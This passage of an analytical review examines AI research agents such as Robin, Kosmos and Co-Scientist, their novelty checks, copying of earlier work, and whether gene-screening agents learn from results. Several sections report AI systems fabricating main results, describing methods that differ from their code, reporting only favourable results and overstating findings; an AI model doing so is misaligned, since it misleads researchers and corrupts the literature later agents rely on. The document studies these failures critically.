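The source of Robin's idea is easier to trace. In *Robin*, Ghareeb, Chang and colleagues (2025) gave the system the name of a disease, dry age-related macular degeneration, the leading cause of irreversible sight loss in developed countries. Robin wrote general questions about the disease, and Crow answered them from the literature. After reviewing 151 papers, Robin proposed ten mechanisms that might cause the disease, each with a laboratory test for drugs that act on that mechanism.

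A language model compared these proposals in pairs, and the top-ranked one involved the retinal pigment epithelium, a layer of cells that supports the light-sensitive cells of the eye. This layer engulfs and digests fragments that the light-sensitive cells shed, a process called phagocytosis. Phagocytosis works less well with age, and worse still in people with macular degeneration, so Robin proposed looking for drugs that would improve it.

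Crow then reviewed about 400 papers on phagocytosis and on treatments for the disease, and Robin used the results to propose 30 existing drugs. Falcon wrote a detailed report on each, and another tournament ranked the drugs. The researchers tested the top five candidates, one of which was a pair of drugs. Robin had suggested feeding the cells fragments of light-sensitive cells, as happens in the eye, but the team used beads that glow once engulfed, because these were easier to obtain. A flow cytometer measured the glow in individual cells, and Robin's data-analysis agent, Finch, analysed the readings.

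One of the five, Y-27632, increased phagocytosis. It inhibits ROCK, an enzyme that helps control a cell's internal skeleton. Ghareeb and colleagues looked into why Robin had chosen it and found that the literature search had included a single paper on the subject. That paper had already shown that Y-27632 improves phagocytosis in retinal cells from human donors whose cells were poor at it. Robin's first success therefore came close to repeating a published experiment. The new part was connecting this effect with a treatment for dry macular degeneration.

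The next steps depended more on data. At Robin's suggestion, the researchers measured gene activity in cells treated with Y-27632, and Finch found that the activity of ABCA1 had tripled. The reason this gene might matter came from existing knowledge. ABCA1 makes a pump that moves fats out of cells, and it belongs to the same family as ABCA4, which other researchers had identified as a target in macular degeneration.

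Robin also used the first results to propose a second round of drugs, and the researchers tested ten. The best was ripasudil, another ROCK inhibitor, which doctors in Japan already use to treat glaucoma. The first experiment gave Robin a reason to favour ROCK inhibitors, but the information that ripasudil was already used in the eye must have come from the literature or from the model's training.

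The size of ripasudil's effect is uncertain. Finch calculated that the drug increased phagocytosis 7.5-fold over untreated cells, but a human analysis of the same experiment found a 1.75-fold increase. The preprint does not explain the gap, though it does point out that analysts make different choices about which cells to count. The cutoff for counting a cell can greatly change the fold increase. In a hypothetical example, if 2% of untreated cells and 15% of treated cells pass a strict cutoff, the increase is 7.5-fold. With a looser cutoff, the same cells might give 40% and 70%, which is a 1.75-fold increase.

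The novelty of the idea is also debatable. The preprint's abstract says nobody had previously proposed ripasudil for dry macular degeneration. Its discussion section acknowledges that others had suggested ROCK inhibitors for the wet form, in which abnormal blood vessels grow under the retina, and claims only that Robin was the first to propose them for the dry form because of their effect on phagocytosis. This narrower claim is easier to defend, but a specialist might still consider the proposal a natural next step, since an earlier paper had shown the effect in human retinal cells and phagocytosis was already known to fail in the disease. The experiments used beads and cultured cells for a few hours, so they don't show whether ripasudil would slow the loss of sight.

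The preprint describes Robin as automating the key intellectual steps of science. Nature Asia's announcement of the Nature papers described both Robin and Co-Scientist as tools to assist researchers, not replace them. This more modest description fits the experiments better. People changed the test material, ran the experiments and wrote the detailed prompts that Finch needs. They also had to supply the protocols, because Robin writes only outlines.

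### How Kosmos divides its work

Robin starts from the name of a disease, but Kosmos starts from a dataset and a research objective. Mitchener, Yiu and colleagues (2025), in *Kosmos*, built it to work for up to 12 hours without losing track of what it is doing, a common problem for agents that take many steps. In each cycle, it launches up to ten tasks in parallel, giving some to an agent that searches the literature and others to an agent that writes and runs code to analyse the data.

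The agents share information through a store of findings that the developers call a structured world model. After each cycle, Kosmos adds a summary of every task's results to the store, then uses it to choose the next tasks. Kosmos can therefore search the literature because of a pattern it found in the data, or run a new analysis because of something it read in a paper. At the end, it writes three or four reports in which every statement cites either a paper or the code behind it.

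An average Kosmos run includes 166 rounds of data analysis and 36 of literature search, so more than four fifths of the rounds are data analysis. But the literature agent reads about 1,500 papers per run, and reading would take a person slightly more than half of the total time, by Mitchener and colleagues' estimate. They assume 15 minutes for a paper and two hours for an analysis, which makes 375 hours of reading and 332 hours of analysis. From these figures, they estimate that a run does about four months of expert work. This probably overstates the time saved, because a human expert would presumably read far fewer papers to answer the same question.

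To measure accuracy, the researchers had scientists check 102 statements from three Kosmos reports without seeing the code or papers that Kosmos had cited. The scientists supported 79.4% of the statements overall. They supported 85.5% of statements based on data analysis (47 of 55), 82.1% of statements from the literature (23 of 28), and 57.9% of synthesis statements (11 of 19), in which Kosmos interprets data and literature together.

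With only 19 synthesis statements, the true rate could plausibly be from about 36% to 77%. The low score is still a concern, because new discoveries are most likely to appear in synthesis statements. Kosmos can be right about both a measurement and a paper, then draw a conclusion that neither supports. The test based on Cochrane reviews showed a similar weakness.

### What data and papers gave Kosmos in the hypothermia case

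One of Kosmos's tests shows the division of labour fairly clearly. Researchers had activated neurons that control body temperature in mice, which let the animals cool to about 22 °C and protected their brains from injury. Activating the same neurons did not protect mice that the researchers kept warm. The team measured small molecules in the animals' brains to find out why cooling helped, and gave Kosmos these measurements before publishing its own analysis.

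The data led Kosmos to focus on nucleotides, the building blocks of DNA and RNA. In the cooled brains, levels of the raw materials for making nucleotides had fallen, while levels of several finished nucleotides had risen. This would be expected if cells were recycling old parts, a process called salvage, which takes less energy than making nucleotides from scratch. The literature agent then found papers that described salvage as a way to save energy when cells are cold or short of oxygen. Kosmos thus used the measurements to infer what had changed, and the papers to explain why the change might protect the brain.

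The split is less clean than this suggests. Kosmos identified the nucleotide pathway with a standard analysis that relies on lists of which molecules belong to which pathway, and people compiled those lists from decades of published research. The model must also have known about salvage from its training to recognise the pattern. One could find out what run-time reading added by rerunning Kosmos on the same data with the literature agent switched off.

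Kosmos reached the same main conclusion as the human team, and its estimates for the 15 most affected molecules were almost identical to theirs. The similar estimates are not very surprising, since both analysed the same measurements. Agreement on the explanation is more impressive, but the human team had already done much of the scientific work by designing the experiment and including the warm mice as a control. Kosmos also went further than the data allowed when it tried to rule out that cells were making new nucleotides from scratch. That question needs measurements over time, but the samples came from a single moment.

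Mitchener and colleagues report seven discoveries from Kosmos. Three reproduce findings that the system had not looked up, and four add something new, such as a mechanism of ageing in neurons and genetic evidence that the enzyme SOD2 may reduce scarring of the heart. For each discovery, human scientists supplied the dataset and an expert checked the result.

### Co-Scientist since summer 2026

Google DeepMind announced in May 2026 that it was opening Co-Scientist to individual researchers. In August, *Accelerating Scientific Research with Gemini in the Real-World* (Schmidgall, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) described an extended version that also helps to run experiments and writes papers. The paper presents it as progress towards a closed loop, in which the results of one round of experiments determine the next. *Autonomous Research Agents* found only nine closed-loop systems among those it surveyed.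 Only one of the nine, a 2020 materials system called CAMEO that did not use a language model, had outside confirmation of its loop from physical experiments.

In one project, the extended Co-Scientist designed a safer way to make MXenes, a family of very thin materials that chemists usually produce with hazardous etching chemicals. The experiment produced a layered material that resembles the target, but its atomic structure is still unconfirmed. TechFeed, a Japanese technology site, reports that this took 25 rounds of human feedback. The system also adapted recipes for three ultra-thin semiconductors to the laboratory's equipment in minutes instead of days. Each recipe worked on the first attempt, though the crystals were smaller and less even than those from an optimised recipe.

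In a biology project that relied mainly on images, Co-Scientist predicted the patterns that colonies of engineered bacteria would form at different concentrations of a chemical. Its predictions matched unpublished results on three of four measures of shape. According to TechFeed, the researchers acknowledge that the predictions worked only for conditions between those the system had already seen. Papers seem to have contributed less here than in the phage case, since the system could work from examples of the patterns.

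In computer science, Co-Scientist designed a medical question-answering system called Agent_H with almost no human help. Agent_H beat six leading models on a health benchmark. Three doctors then compared its answers with those of Gemini 3.1 Pro without knowing which was which. They rated Agent_H significantly better in only one of nine categories, the risk of harmful answers. This improvement is worthwhile but much smaller than the benchmark results suggested.

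When the extended system writes a paper, a checking module compares each numerical claim with the logs from the code that produced it and removes claims that don't match. Thirty experts reviewed 150 AI-written papers without knowing which system had written them. TechFeed reports that the main results were fabricated in 4% of papers from Co-Scientist with its reliability modules, 46% without them, and 90% of papers from a rival system. Samuel Schmidgall, the lead author, told The Decoder that some papers still describe methods that differ from the code or report only the favourable results.

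These remaining errors matter because literature-reading agents can use AI-written papers as sources. *Autonomous Research Agents* warns that a fabricated result needs to pass the checks only once to enter a store of knowledge that later runs treat as established. Comparing a paper with its logs reduces that risk for the system that wrote it, but an agent that finds the paper later will usually have only the text.

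## Can a system tell that an idea is new without searching the literature?

Several of the disputes over Co-Scientist and Robin were about whether an idea was new, and no experiment could have settled them. Robin's flow cytometer readings showed that ripasudil increased phagocytosis in retinal cells, but they would have been the same if other groups had already proposed the drug for macular degeneration. Whether an idea is new depends on what people have already written, so a system has to compare the idea with that record or with something made from it, such as a database or a model's memory of its training text.

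### New, true and useful

Novelty, truth and usefulness are separate properties of an idea. A drug helps a patient just as much no matter who thought of it first, but a laboratory that doesn't know about earlier work may pay to repeat it.

The difference between a correct result and a new one is clearest in mathematics, because a computer can check a proof written in a formal language such as Lean. A correct proof passes this check whether it is new or was published in 1950. In *OEIS Open*, Adamczewski (2026) gave language models 492 open conjectures from an online encyclopedia of number sequences, and they settled 147 with a budget of $50 per attempt. On a random subset of 100, access to 476,000 mathematics papers did not improve the results beyond what the models achieved with their training alone. Passing a Lean check also doesn't show that a theorem matters, and Adamczewski describes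 the significance of these conjectures as uncertain.

### Co-Scientist's reviewer with and without search

Gottweis and colleagues tested how much Co-Scientist's reviewing agent depends on search. They gave it published ideas known to be correct, which a good reviewer would score low for novelty and high for correctness. They also tested it on GPQA, a set of difficult multiple-choice science questions.

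| Test of the reviewing agent | Without search | With search |
|---|---|---|
| Novelty score for published ideas, out of 10 (lower is better) | 6.14 | 2.38 |
| Correctness score for the same ideas, out of 10 (higher is better) | 7.4 | 8.46 |
| AUC on GPQA (higher is better) | 0.643 | 0.651 |

AUC, the area under the curve, measures how well a reviewer's scores separate right answers from wrong ones. It is the probability that a randomly chosen right answer scores higher than a randomly chosen wrong one, counting a tie as half. Random scores give 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1. In 1,000 random pairs of one right and one wrong answer, the agent would score the right answer higher about 643 times without search and 651 times with it.

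Search therefore made a large difference to judging novelty and almost none to judging answers on GPQA. Correctness scores rose by an amount in between, but some of that rise probably came from finding the papers that reported the ideas, which isn't possible for a hypothesis nobody has published.

These scores came from automatic evaluation, with Gemini 2.0 Flash as the underlying model, and a newer model might have memorized more of the published ideas. The novelty test also contained only old ideas, so a reviewer that gave every idea a 2 would have passed. A better test would also include new ideas and check that they scored high.

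The experts who ranked Co-Scientist's hypotheses against those of other models also gave Co-Scientist's hypotheses an average novelty rating of 3.64 out of 5. They were asked to judge whether, to the best of their knowledge, anyone had published the idea before. An expert's knowledge is a reasonable guide in a narrow field, but experts can fail to notice that an idea was copied if they aren't checking for it.

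### AI-written ideas that copy earlier work

Gupta and Pruthi (2025), in *All That Glitters is Not Novel*, asked 13 experts to look for copying in 50 AI-written research documents about language processing. Of these, 36 were new proposals that Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote using a program released by Chenglei Si and colleagues. The other 14 were examples that developers had chosen to publish: four proposals from Si's team and ten papers from The AI Scientist, an early system for automating machine-learning research.

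Gupta and Pruthi told the experts to presume plagiarism and search for the source. A document got a score of 5 if its method matched one or two earlier papers step by step, and 4 if it combined a significant part of its method from two or three papers without credit. For every document that scored 4 or 5, Gupta and Pruthi wrote to the source papers' authors and adjusted the scores after their replies. The authors confirmed 12 cases, or 24% of the documents. The share was 36% when cases whose authors could not be reached were included.

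One of the published examples proposed a way to measure how uncertain a language model is about its answers. Its method matched that of a 2023 paper part by part, but it used the term "resonance graph" where the paper had "weighted adjacency matrix". Expert reviewers had not noticed the match in the earlier study by Si's team, which found that experts rated AI-written proposals as more novel than human ones.

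People who are told to find plagiarism may find too much of it, and in four cases the source authors lowered a score by two points or more. Gupta and Pruthi still regard 24% as a lower bound, because the experts had limited time to search. More importantly, nobody examined human-written proposals in the same way, so the study shows that copying is common in AI-written ideas, but not that it is more common than in people's ideas.

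The program that wrote the 36 proposals already had a novelty check, in which a model searched Semantic Scholar, picked the ten most similar papers and compared each with the proposal. The check removed only about 1% of proposals. To see where such checks fail, Gupta and Pruthi had GPT-4o write disguised copies of 480 papers, then measured how often two models detected the copying.

| What the model could use | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | GPT-4o |
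|---|---|---|
| The source paper itself | 88.8% | 89.0% |
| Only its trained-in knowledge | 1.3% | 32.7% |
| Semantic Scholar search | 51.3% | 68.5% |

Checking from memory alone worked poorly, and GPT-4o may have scored better only because it had written the copies. Both models usually recognised a copy when they had the source in front of them, so the main difficulty was finding the right paper. The searches probably missed it because the copies' wording was disguised. Gaps in Semantic Scholar can't explain the misses, since the researchers had taken the 480 papers from its search results. On a smaller set of 36 copies, OpenScholar and the commercial plagiarism checker Turnitin detected none.

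A check that misses a third of copies can let many through. Suppose 30 of 120 ideas are copies, and the check catches 20 of them without rejecting any new ideas. Ten of the 100 ideas that pass are then copies. The models in this test date from 2024, and current agents are much better at finding papers, so they would probably miss fewer.

### GPT-5 and the Erdős problems

The mathematician Paul Erdős left behind a great many unsolved problems. Thomas Bloom, a mathematician at the University of Manchester, runs a website that lists them and marks each as open or solved. In October 2025 Kevin Weil, a vice president at OpenAI, announced that GPT-5 had found solutions to ten "previously unsolved" Erdős problems.

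According to *Did OpenAI's latest AI model solve famously difficult math problems?* (Nusca, 2025), Bloom replied that GPT-5 had found papers that already solved the problems, and that "open" on the website meant only that he didn't know of a solution. Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, called the episode embarrassing, and the announcement soon disappeared. But Bloom called GPT-5's ability to search the literature useful and impressive.

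Mehtaab Sawhney and Mark Sellke describe the search in *Early science acceleration experiments with GPT-5* (2025). At the end of October, the website listed 685 of its 1,105 problems as open. The researchers gave GPT-5 a link to, or screenshot of, each open problem and told it to search for a solution even though the problem was labeled open. It found published solutions to ten problems and noteworthy partial progress on ten more. The researchers saw no invented references, but the model sometimes overstated partial results.

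Some of these papers were very hard to find by ordinary means. One solved a more general problem in different vocabulary and mentioned neither Erdős nor his question. Another solution was a brief comment between two theorems in a 1961 paper, which even a published review of the paper had overlooked. Most of the work behind this solution was in an earlier paper in German, which GPT-5 translated and explained so the researchers could check it.

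The mistake in the announcement was to treat the label "open" as proof that no solution existed. The search worked as a novelty check should and led to a correction on the website. Bloom, Terence Tao and others later began posting failed searches there too. Sawhney and Sellke call a failed search a "soft certificate" that a solution is unlikely to be in print.

### Rediscovery without a source

Novelty is harder to check when a model produces the argument itself. *Early science acceleration experiments with GPT-5* includes a cautionary example from Venkatesan Guruswami and Parikshit Gopalan, who asked GPT-5 a question about error-correcting codes that had interested them for years. After several faulty attempts, the model gave an elegant proof of half the answer, and they worked out the other half themselves. They then learned that Noga Alon had posted the full result nearly three years earlier,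 including exactly the proof GPT-5 had given. When they later asked GPT-5 Pro for information about the question, it named Alon's paper.

Feng, Trinh and colleagues (2026) ran into this problem on a larger scale in *Semi-Autonomous Mathematics Discovery with Gemini*. In December 2025 they ran Aletheia, a mathematics agent from Google DeepMind, on the 700 Erdős problems then marked as open. Mathematicians graded 200 candidate solutions and found 63 technically correct, but only 13 answered the question Erdős had meant to ask. Of these 13, five seemed to be new. Another five were existing solutions that Aletheia had found. Aletheia had worked out the remaining three itself, but the researchers later found earlier solutions to the same problems.

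The slowest part of the project was checking whether the correct solutions were already in the literature and whether they addressed the intended problem. The number of apparently new solutions fell from nine to five as the team and outside experts looked further. Feng and colleagues read the agent's reasoning logs for the three rediscoveries and found no direct copying, but they could not rule out that the model had absorbed the solutions in training, a risk they call "subconscious plagiarism". Turning search off would not remove this risk, and it would take away the system's best way to find the source.

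*From Solvers to Research* (2026), a survey of AI in formal mathematics, gives later figures from a public record of AI work on Erdős problems. By the end of June 2026, the record listed 57 problems on which AI had worked largely alone and nobody had found comparable literature, and another 24 for which somebody later found some. These are not success rates, because the entries include partial and incorrect solutions. The counts can also change, since a problem can move to the second group if somebody finds an old paper with a comparable result.

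AI has since solved Erdős problems that really were open. Adamczewski and Bloom (2026), in *FrontierMath Erdős*, single out three, including the unit distance conjecture, which an OpenAI model disproved in May 2026. All three were famous and the subject of many papers, so it is very unlikely that everyone had overlooked an existing solution. For an obscure problem, a failed search is much weaker evidence that no solution exists. Adamczewski and Bloom add that even a famous problem may be solved by a small change to a known method, so a new result need not contain a significant new idea.

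### Could a register of known results do the check?

A curated database of known results would let a system look up an idea without reading papers. *From Solvers to Research* describes Palomar, a database of this kind for mathematics that stores fixed versions of Lean proofs, each with a plain-language description. Software checks that each proof establishes its formal statement, but experts still have to judge whether the result is new.

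Such a register could help with differences in vocabulary. If it held a general theorem in Lean, a program could try to derive the solution to an Erdős problem from that theorem, whatever words the original paper used. But the register can only contain what somebody has entered. Bloom's website is also a register, and its "open" labels were wrong for the ten problems in OpenAI's announcement.

Passing remarks are especially easy for curators to leave out. Feng and colleagues found that an offhand comment in a 1981 paper answered one Erdős problem, apparently without its authors realising. A 1947 paper contained a counterexample to another problem, decades before Erdős posed it. Curators would have had to record both details before anyone knew they mattered.

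In biology, the answer also depends on how finely a register divides its subject. A list of drugs and the diseases they might treat could have no entry linking KIRA6 to acute myeloid leukaemia, which would make Co-Scientist's proposal look entirely new. A list of protein targets would show that researchers had already explored KIRA6's target, IRE1α, in that disease. Similarly, the ripasudil proposal might look old in a register that treats wet and dry macular degeneration as one disease, but new in one that separates them. A system that reads the papers can see what the earlier work did and judge how close it comes to the proposal.

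Either method can show that an idea is old by finding a match, but finding none doesn't prove that the idea is new. An idea that five laboratories tried and dropped without publishing will look new in the literature and in any register built from it. A register that also accepted reports of failed experiments directly from laboratories could include some of these ideas.

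## Do agents choose experiments from what they have read or from the results they get?

A laboratory with a new idea still has to decide what to test first. Researchers have studied this choice closely in perturbation screens, in which they switch many genes off or on, often with the gene-editing tool CRISPR, and measure the effect of each. A screen might look for genes that control how much interleukin-2, an immune signal, a T cell produces. Humans have about 19,000 protein-coding genes, and often only a small share of them affect what a screen measures. A laboratory that can't afford to test them all has to work in batches and choose carefully which genes to include in each.

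An agent can choose experiments based on what its language model learned from papers in training, on papers it looks up, or on the results of earlier batches. The final score doesn't show which of these it used. Two agents could find the same number of useful genes, one by recalling well-known biology and the other by learning from its experiments, but only the second would be much help on a subject that few people have written about.

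### Bayesian optimisation and the cold start

The standard way to choose experiments from results is Bayesian optimisation. A statistical model, called a surrogate, learns from the results so far, predicts the outcome of every untested experiment and estimates how uncertain each prediction is. A rule called the acquisition function then picks what to test next. One common rule, the upper confidence bound, gives each candidate x the score

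μ(x) + κσ(x),

where μ is the predicted outcome, σ is its uncertainty and κ sets how much the laboratory values exploring. Suppose κ is 1. A gene with a predicted effect of 0.5 and an uncertainty of 0.1 scores 0.6, while a gene with a predicted effect of 0.3 and an uncertainty of 0.4 scores 0.7. The method tests the second gene, because it might turn out to be much better than predicted. The laboratory then adds the result to the data, updates the surrogate and repeats the process.

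Before the first batch, the surrogate has no results to learn from and so has little basis for ranking one gene above another, which is known as the cold start problem. Hur and Lee (2026) point out in *Compressing the Validation Bottleneck* that ordinary Bayesian optimisation uses expert knowledge only indirectly, for example through limits that people set on the search. A language model can start from a written description of the experiment and whatever it has already learned about the genes.

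### BioDiscoveryAgent

*BioDiscoveryAgent* (Roohani, Lee and colleagues, 2024) tested whether that head start was useful. In each round, the agent gives a language model a short description of the screen and the results so far. The model reflects on them, writes a plan and picks the next 128 genes, for a total of 640 over five rounds. The researchers simulated the experiments with six completed screens, looking up the recorded result for each gene the agent picked. The smallest screen covered 1,061 genes, so the agent picked 32 per round for that one.

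A gene counts as a hit if its measured effect passes a set threshold, and the score is

hit ratio = hits found / all true hits in the screen.

Suppose a screen covers 18,000 genes and 900 of them are true hits. Choosing 640 genes at random would find 900 × 640 / 18,000 = 32 hits on average, a hit ratio (the share of true hits found) of about 0.036. In the five larger screens, random choice scored between 0.031 and 0.037. Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored between 0.042 and 0.130 on the same screens, equivalent to between 38 and 117 hits in the example. Even a good agent missed most of the hits because it could test so few genes.

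Without reading any papers during the run, Claude 3.5 Sonnet found 21% more hits on average than the best Bayesian optimisation method for each screen. That average depends heavily on one screen, of engineered T cells, where the agent found nearly twice as many hits as the best alternative. On the other five screens, it found between 11% fewer and 11% more. The T-cell screen was unpublished, so the model can't have memorised its results, though it had presumably learned a lot about T cells from other papers.

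The agent's advantage was more consistent on non-essential genes. Cells need essential genes to survive, so disturbing one has a strong effect in almost any screen and tells a biologist little about the process under study. When Roohani and colleagues counted only non-essential genes, the agent found 46% more hits on average and did better on all six screens.

### What search, pathways and results each added

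Reading papers during the run hardly helped. Roohani and colleagues let the agent search PubMed, a database of biomedical papers, and add summaries of the top five papers to its instructions. This changed Claude 3.5 Sonnet's hit ratio by −6% to +6%, depending on the screen. It lowered the smaller Claude 3 Haiku's ratio by 4% to 22% on four of the six screens, because the model kept searching for a few simple keywords and retrieved irrelevant papers.

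One published log shows how this happens. The screen was for genes that control the *production* of interferon gamma, another immune signal, but several of the papers the agent found were about how cells *respond* to it. One paper described a protein, STUB1, that breaks down the receptor for interferon gamma. In its summary, the agent wrongly took this as a sign that disturbing STUB1 might increase production.

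A second tool looked up the hits so far in Reactome, a curated database of biological pathways, and suggested other genes from the same pathways. It raised Haiku's hit ratio by between 14% and 44% on five of the six screens but made little consistent difference to Sonnet. On some screens, 14% to 28% of the new genes that Haiku proposed with tools were genes that Sonnet had proposed without them. Sonnet, the larger model, seems to have learned some of the same facts in training. Reading likewise helped small models more than large ones in the earlier tests.

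Roohani and colleagues separated the effect of the agent's prior knowledge from the effect of experimental results by hiding either the aim of the screen or the results from the agent. They ran it for 30 rounds of 32 genes. The table gives hit ratios for an older model, Claude v1, on the interferon gamma screen. Choosing genes at random would give a hit ratio of about 0.051 after 30 rounds.

| What the model could see | After 10 rounds | After 20 rounds | After 30 rounds |
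|---|---|---|---|
| Aim and results | 0.056 | 0.084 | 0.108 |
| Aim only | 0.048 | 0.073 | 0.087 |
| Results only | 0.029 | 0.070 | 0.106 |

Knowing the aim gave the agent a better start, but an agent that never knew it had almost caught up by the end. Claude 3.5 Sonnet showed a similar pattern. Results mattered less on a screen for interleukin-2, where hiding them lowered Claude v1's final ratio only from 0.114 to 0.107.

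All three versions of the agent could see the gene names. When a gene turns out to be a hit, a model can recall from training which other genes work with it, so even the "results only" agent was using knowledge from papers. Replacing the names with codes would prevent this, but the model would then have no way to connect one gene to another unless each code came with measurements of the gene.

### Shuffling the results

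Hiding the results also makes the instructions shorter and changes their form, which could affect a language model in other ways. Gupta, Hartford and Liu (2025), in *LLMs for Bayesian Optimization in Scientific Domains*, used a better control. They gave BioDiscoveryAgent the same genes and the same results, but randomly changed which result went with which gene. An agent that learns from its experiments should do worse with shuffled results, because they will mislead it.

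They ran five rounds of 128 genes on five screens. The table averages the number of hits over the screens.

| Model | Real results | Shuffled results |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 53.1 | 54.1 |
| Llama 3.1 (8 billion parameters) | 36.5 | 39.1 |
| Qwen2 (7 billion parameters) | 27.8 | 30.0 |

None of the models did worse with shuffled results. The Claude figures are the most informative, because random choice found 30.3 hits on average. Qwen2 did no better than chance even with the real results, so shuffling them could hardly have made it do worse.

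The finding for Claude 3.5 Sonnet seems to conflict with the earlier experiment, in which the same model did better when it could see results. The length of the test may explain part of the difference. An agent receives new results four times before its last choice in a five-round test, compared with 29 times in a 30-round test. In the earlier experiment, the advantage of seeing results grew over the later rounds.

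Gupta and colleagues also compared the agent with classical methods, including linear UCB, which applies the upper confidence bound rule to a linear model. They gave linear UCB gene embeddings from the same language model that ran the agent, so that both started with similar knowledge. Linear UCB found more hits in eight of ten comparisons with the two small models. In a separate comparison, it also beat the Claude 3.5 Sonnet agent on all five screens, finding 110 hits against 59 on the interleukin-2 screen.

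A second classical method, a Gaussian process, was much less reliable. It found 148 hits on the interleukin-2 screen but only 23 on the interferon gamma screen, which is below chance. Roohani and colleagues' agent had beaten the classical methods they tried, so the comparison depends a good deal on which classical method is used and how it represents the genes.

The language models' knowledge was still useful, even though the shuffling test had found no sign that Claude models learned from experimental results. Gupta and colleagues built a hybrid in which the model names five genes per round and a program tests the genes most similar to them, measuring similarity with embeddings based on measurements from cancer cells. With Claude Sonnet 4, one version of the hybrid found 179 hits on the interleukin-2 screen, compared with 76 when five randomly chosen genes replaced the model's choices.

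### Newer models do use results

Wainrib, Bodinier and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI Scientist Agents Learn from Lab-in-the-Loop Feedback?*, repeated the shuffling test with a newer model and got a different result. Their data came from Cell Painting, which stains several parts of a cell and measures thousands of features in the images. The agent had to find hits, meaning genes whose removal changed one feature, such as the average brightness of a stain in the nucleus. In each of ten rounds, it chose 100 genes from a list of about 8,000. The researchers ran the task ten times for each of ten features. Random choice found 11.0 hits on average.

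| What the agent received | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Claude Sonnet 4.6 |
|---|---|---|
| No results | 20.1 hits | 20.4 hits |
| Shuffled results | Not tested | 18.4 hits |
| Real results | 21.8 hits | 29.3 hits |

With Sonnet 4.6, real results clearly helped the agent on average, and on several features it did worse with shuffled results than with none. It followed false leads, as expected of an agent that learns from results. On the three hardest features, shuffling reduced its hits by about 30% to 40%.

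For Sonnet 4.5, the gain from real results was too small to distinguish from chance. But about 45% of the genes it proposed when it had results weren't in the dataset, and the software replaced them with random ones. The missing genes were real and often from a sensible family. Sonnet 4.5 may therefore have learned from the results but lost the benefit by proposing genes it couldn't test. Wainrib and colleagues suggest that this problem may also have hidden learning in some earlier studies. They can't say how much of the newer model's improvement came from fixing it, since that model may also know more biology or handle long inputs better.

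Besides the results, the agent received a list of the most common opening letters in the hits' names and an instruction to look for genes with similar names. Biologists often give related genes similar names, so an agent could find many more hits by working through a family once one member was a hit. A simple program that only looked for genes with names similar to those of the hits would be a useful extra control.

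Even without the hint, this kind of learning depends on both results and papers. When the agent found a hit in SWI/SNF, a group of proteins that reshapes packed DNA, it then tested the other members of the group. It learned from the experiment that the group mattered, but it had learned which genes belonged to the group during training.

*Biology-in-the-loop* (Edwards, De Brouwer and colleagues, 2026), a larger study, found that results helped less. It collected 1,389 CRISPR screens and tested language models on 20 of the most recent, again with ten rounds of 100 genes. A model's score was the number of hits it found divided by the number expected from random choice. Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 4.71 with results and 4.38 without, and GLM-5.1, a Chinese model with downloadable weights, scored 4.00 and 3.65. Results therefore raised the scores by about 8% and 10%, compared with 44% for Sonnet 4.6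 in the Cell Painting test.

The hint about gene names may account for some of this gap. Another likely reason is that the models' knowledge was more useful for the CRISPR screens, which left them less to gain from experimental results. Many papers cover the biology that such screens investigate, and Gemini found more than four times as many hits as expected by chance without seeing any results. Few papers discuss which genes change the brightness of a particular stain, and Sonnet 4.6 found less than twice as many hits as expected by chance without seeing results.

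Agents also use results outside biology. In *Prior or Feedback?*, Chan and Mora Jimenez (2026) had DeepSeek V4 Pro choose training settings for a neural network that predicts how waves and fluids move. DeepSeek had 20 trials and could change twelve settings, such as the learning rate. Its first choice, made before it had seen any scores, was typically better than about 92% of random choices. By the end of the trials, it had beaten a form of Bayesian optimisation in 35 of 36 runs.

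Chan and Mora Jimenez then replayed individual decisions after swapping the scores of earlier trials. The model's next choice changed by roughly the equivalent of one setting in twelve, beyond the variation they saw in a control. The control rewrote each score in scientific notation (0.0129 became 1.29e-2) and had no overall effect. The model was therefore responding to which settings had received which scores, not just to a change in the text. The experiment stopped after one choice, so it can't show whether the response was sensible.

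### Too much weight on new results

An agent can respond to results and still use them badly. In *LLM Sequential Decision Making Under Uncertainty in Biochemical Domains*, Akke, Yang and colleagues (2026) tested five leading models on seven published datasets in areas including chemical reactions, protein engineering and catalysts. The models had to find the best combination of options, such as a temperature and a ligand (a molecule that binds to a metal catalyst and changes how it behaves).

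Each model attempted three versions of the task, to test whether names affected its choices. The first version gave the real names of chemicals and proteins and described their properties. The second kept the descriptions but replaced the names with generic labels. The third removed both, leaving only abstract options. Models often did about as well with generic labels as with real names, which suggests that they were reasoning from the described properties more than recalling published results.

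Chemical knowledge helped the models only slightly, if at all. They needed about one fewer batch of experiments on average with the full version than with the abstract version, and the uncertainty range included no benefit. The models beat the best statistical method on two of the seven datasets, which covered solar cell materials and short self-assembling peptides. No version of the agents reliably beat the statistical methods across all seven.

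Prior knowledge sometimes led models to choose worse experiments. In one reaction, GPT-5.4 and Qwen3.5 consistently avoided the ligand that worked best. When given the protein name TrpB, GPT-5.4 chose too many aromatic amino acids, which have ring-shaped side groups, although these did worse on average in that dataset. A Bayesian method with no knowledge of chemistry would start without such preferences, but it would need experiments to learn what a well-informed chemist already knows.

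Akke and colleagues also measured whether the models gave results the right weight. Suppose a model believes there is a 60% chance that a certain ligand is part of the best combination. The next result may raise or lower that figure, but a rational model shouldn't be able to predict which, because it would already have adjusted its belief. Across many decisions, one can fit the line

change in belief = a + M × current belief,

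and a rational model should have a slope M of zero. A negative slope means that high beliefs tend to fall and low ones tend to rise, as happens when a model drops its earlier view too readily. A positive slope means that the model clings to its earlier view.

The slope was negative in all three versions of the task, so the models overreacted to new results. Their beliefs changed most after the first batch, when the data replaced much of what they had believed at the start. Beliefs are hard to measure, so the researchers estimated them in two ways: they had another language model infer them from the written reasoning, and they inferred them from the models' choices. The two estimates agreed fairly well.

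The models also explored too little. They mentioned exploring in 92% of their reasoning, yet they kept choosing combinations close to ones they had already tested. They chose more varied experiments when the researchers removed the history of results from their input, so a reluctance to explore does not fully explain this behavior. Giving them a statistical tool that estimated uncertainty only partly helped.

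Overreaction is almost the opposite of what Gupta and colleagues found, but the two studies used different models and tasks and measured different things. The shuffling test measures whether results lead to more hits, while the slope measures how far beliefs move. A model could revise its beliefs after every batch and still find no more hits than one that ignored its results.

### Handing over from papers to data

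One way to avoid these weaknesses is to let the language model choose only the early experiments. Edwards and colleagues trained a separate model, AssayFormer, which is much more specialised than a language model, on 1,349 earlier CRISPR screens. It learns how a hit on one gene changes the chance of hits on others, and it can apply those patterns to a new screen.

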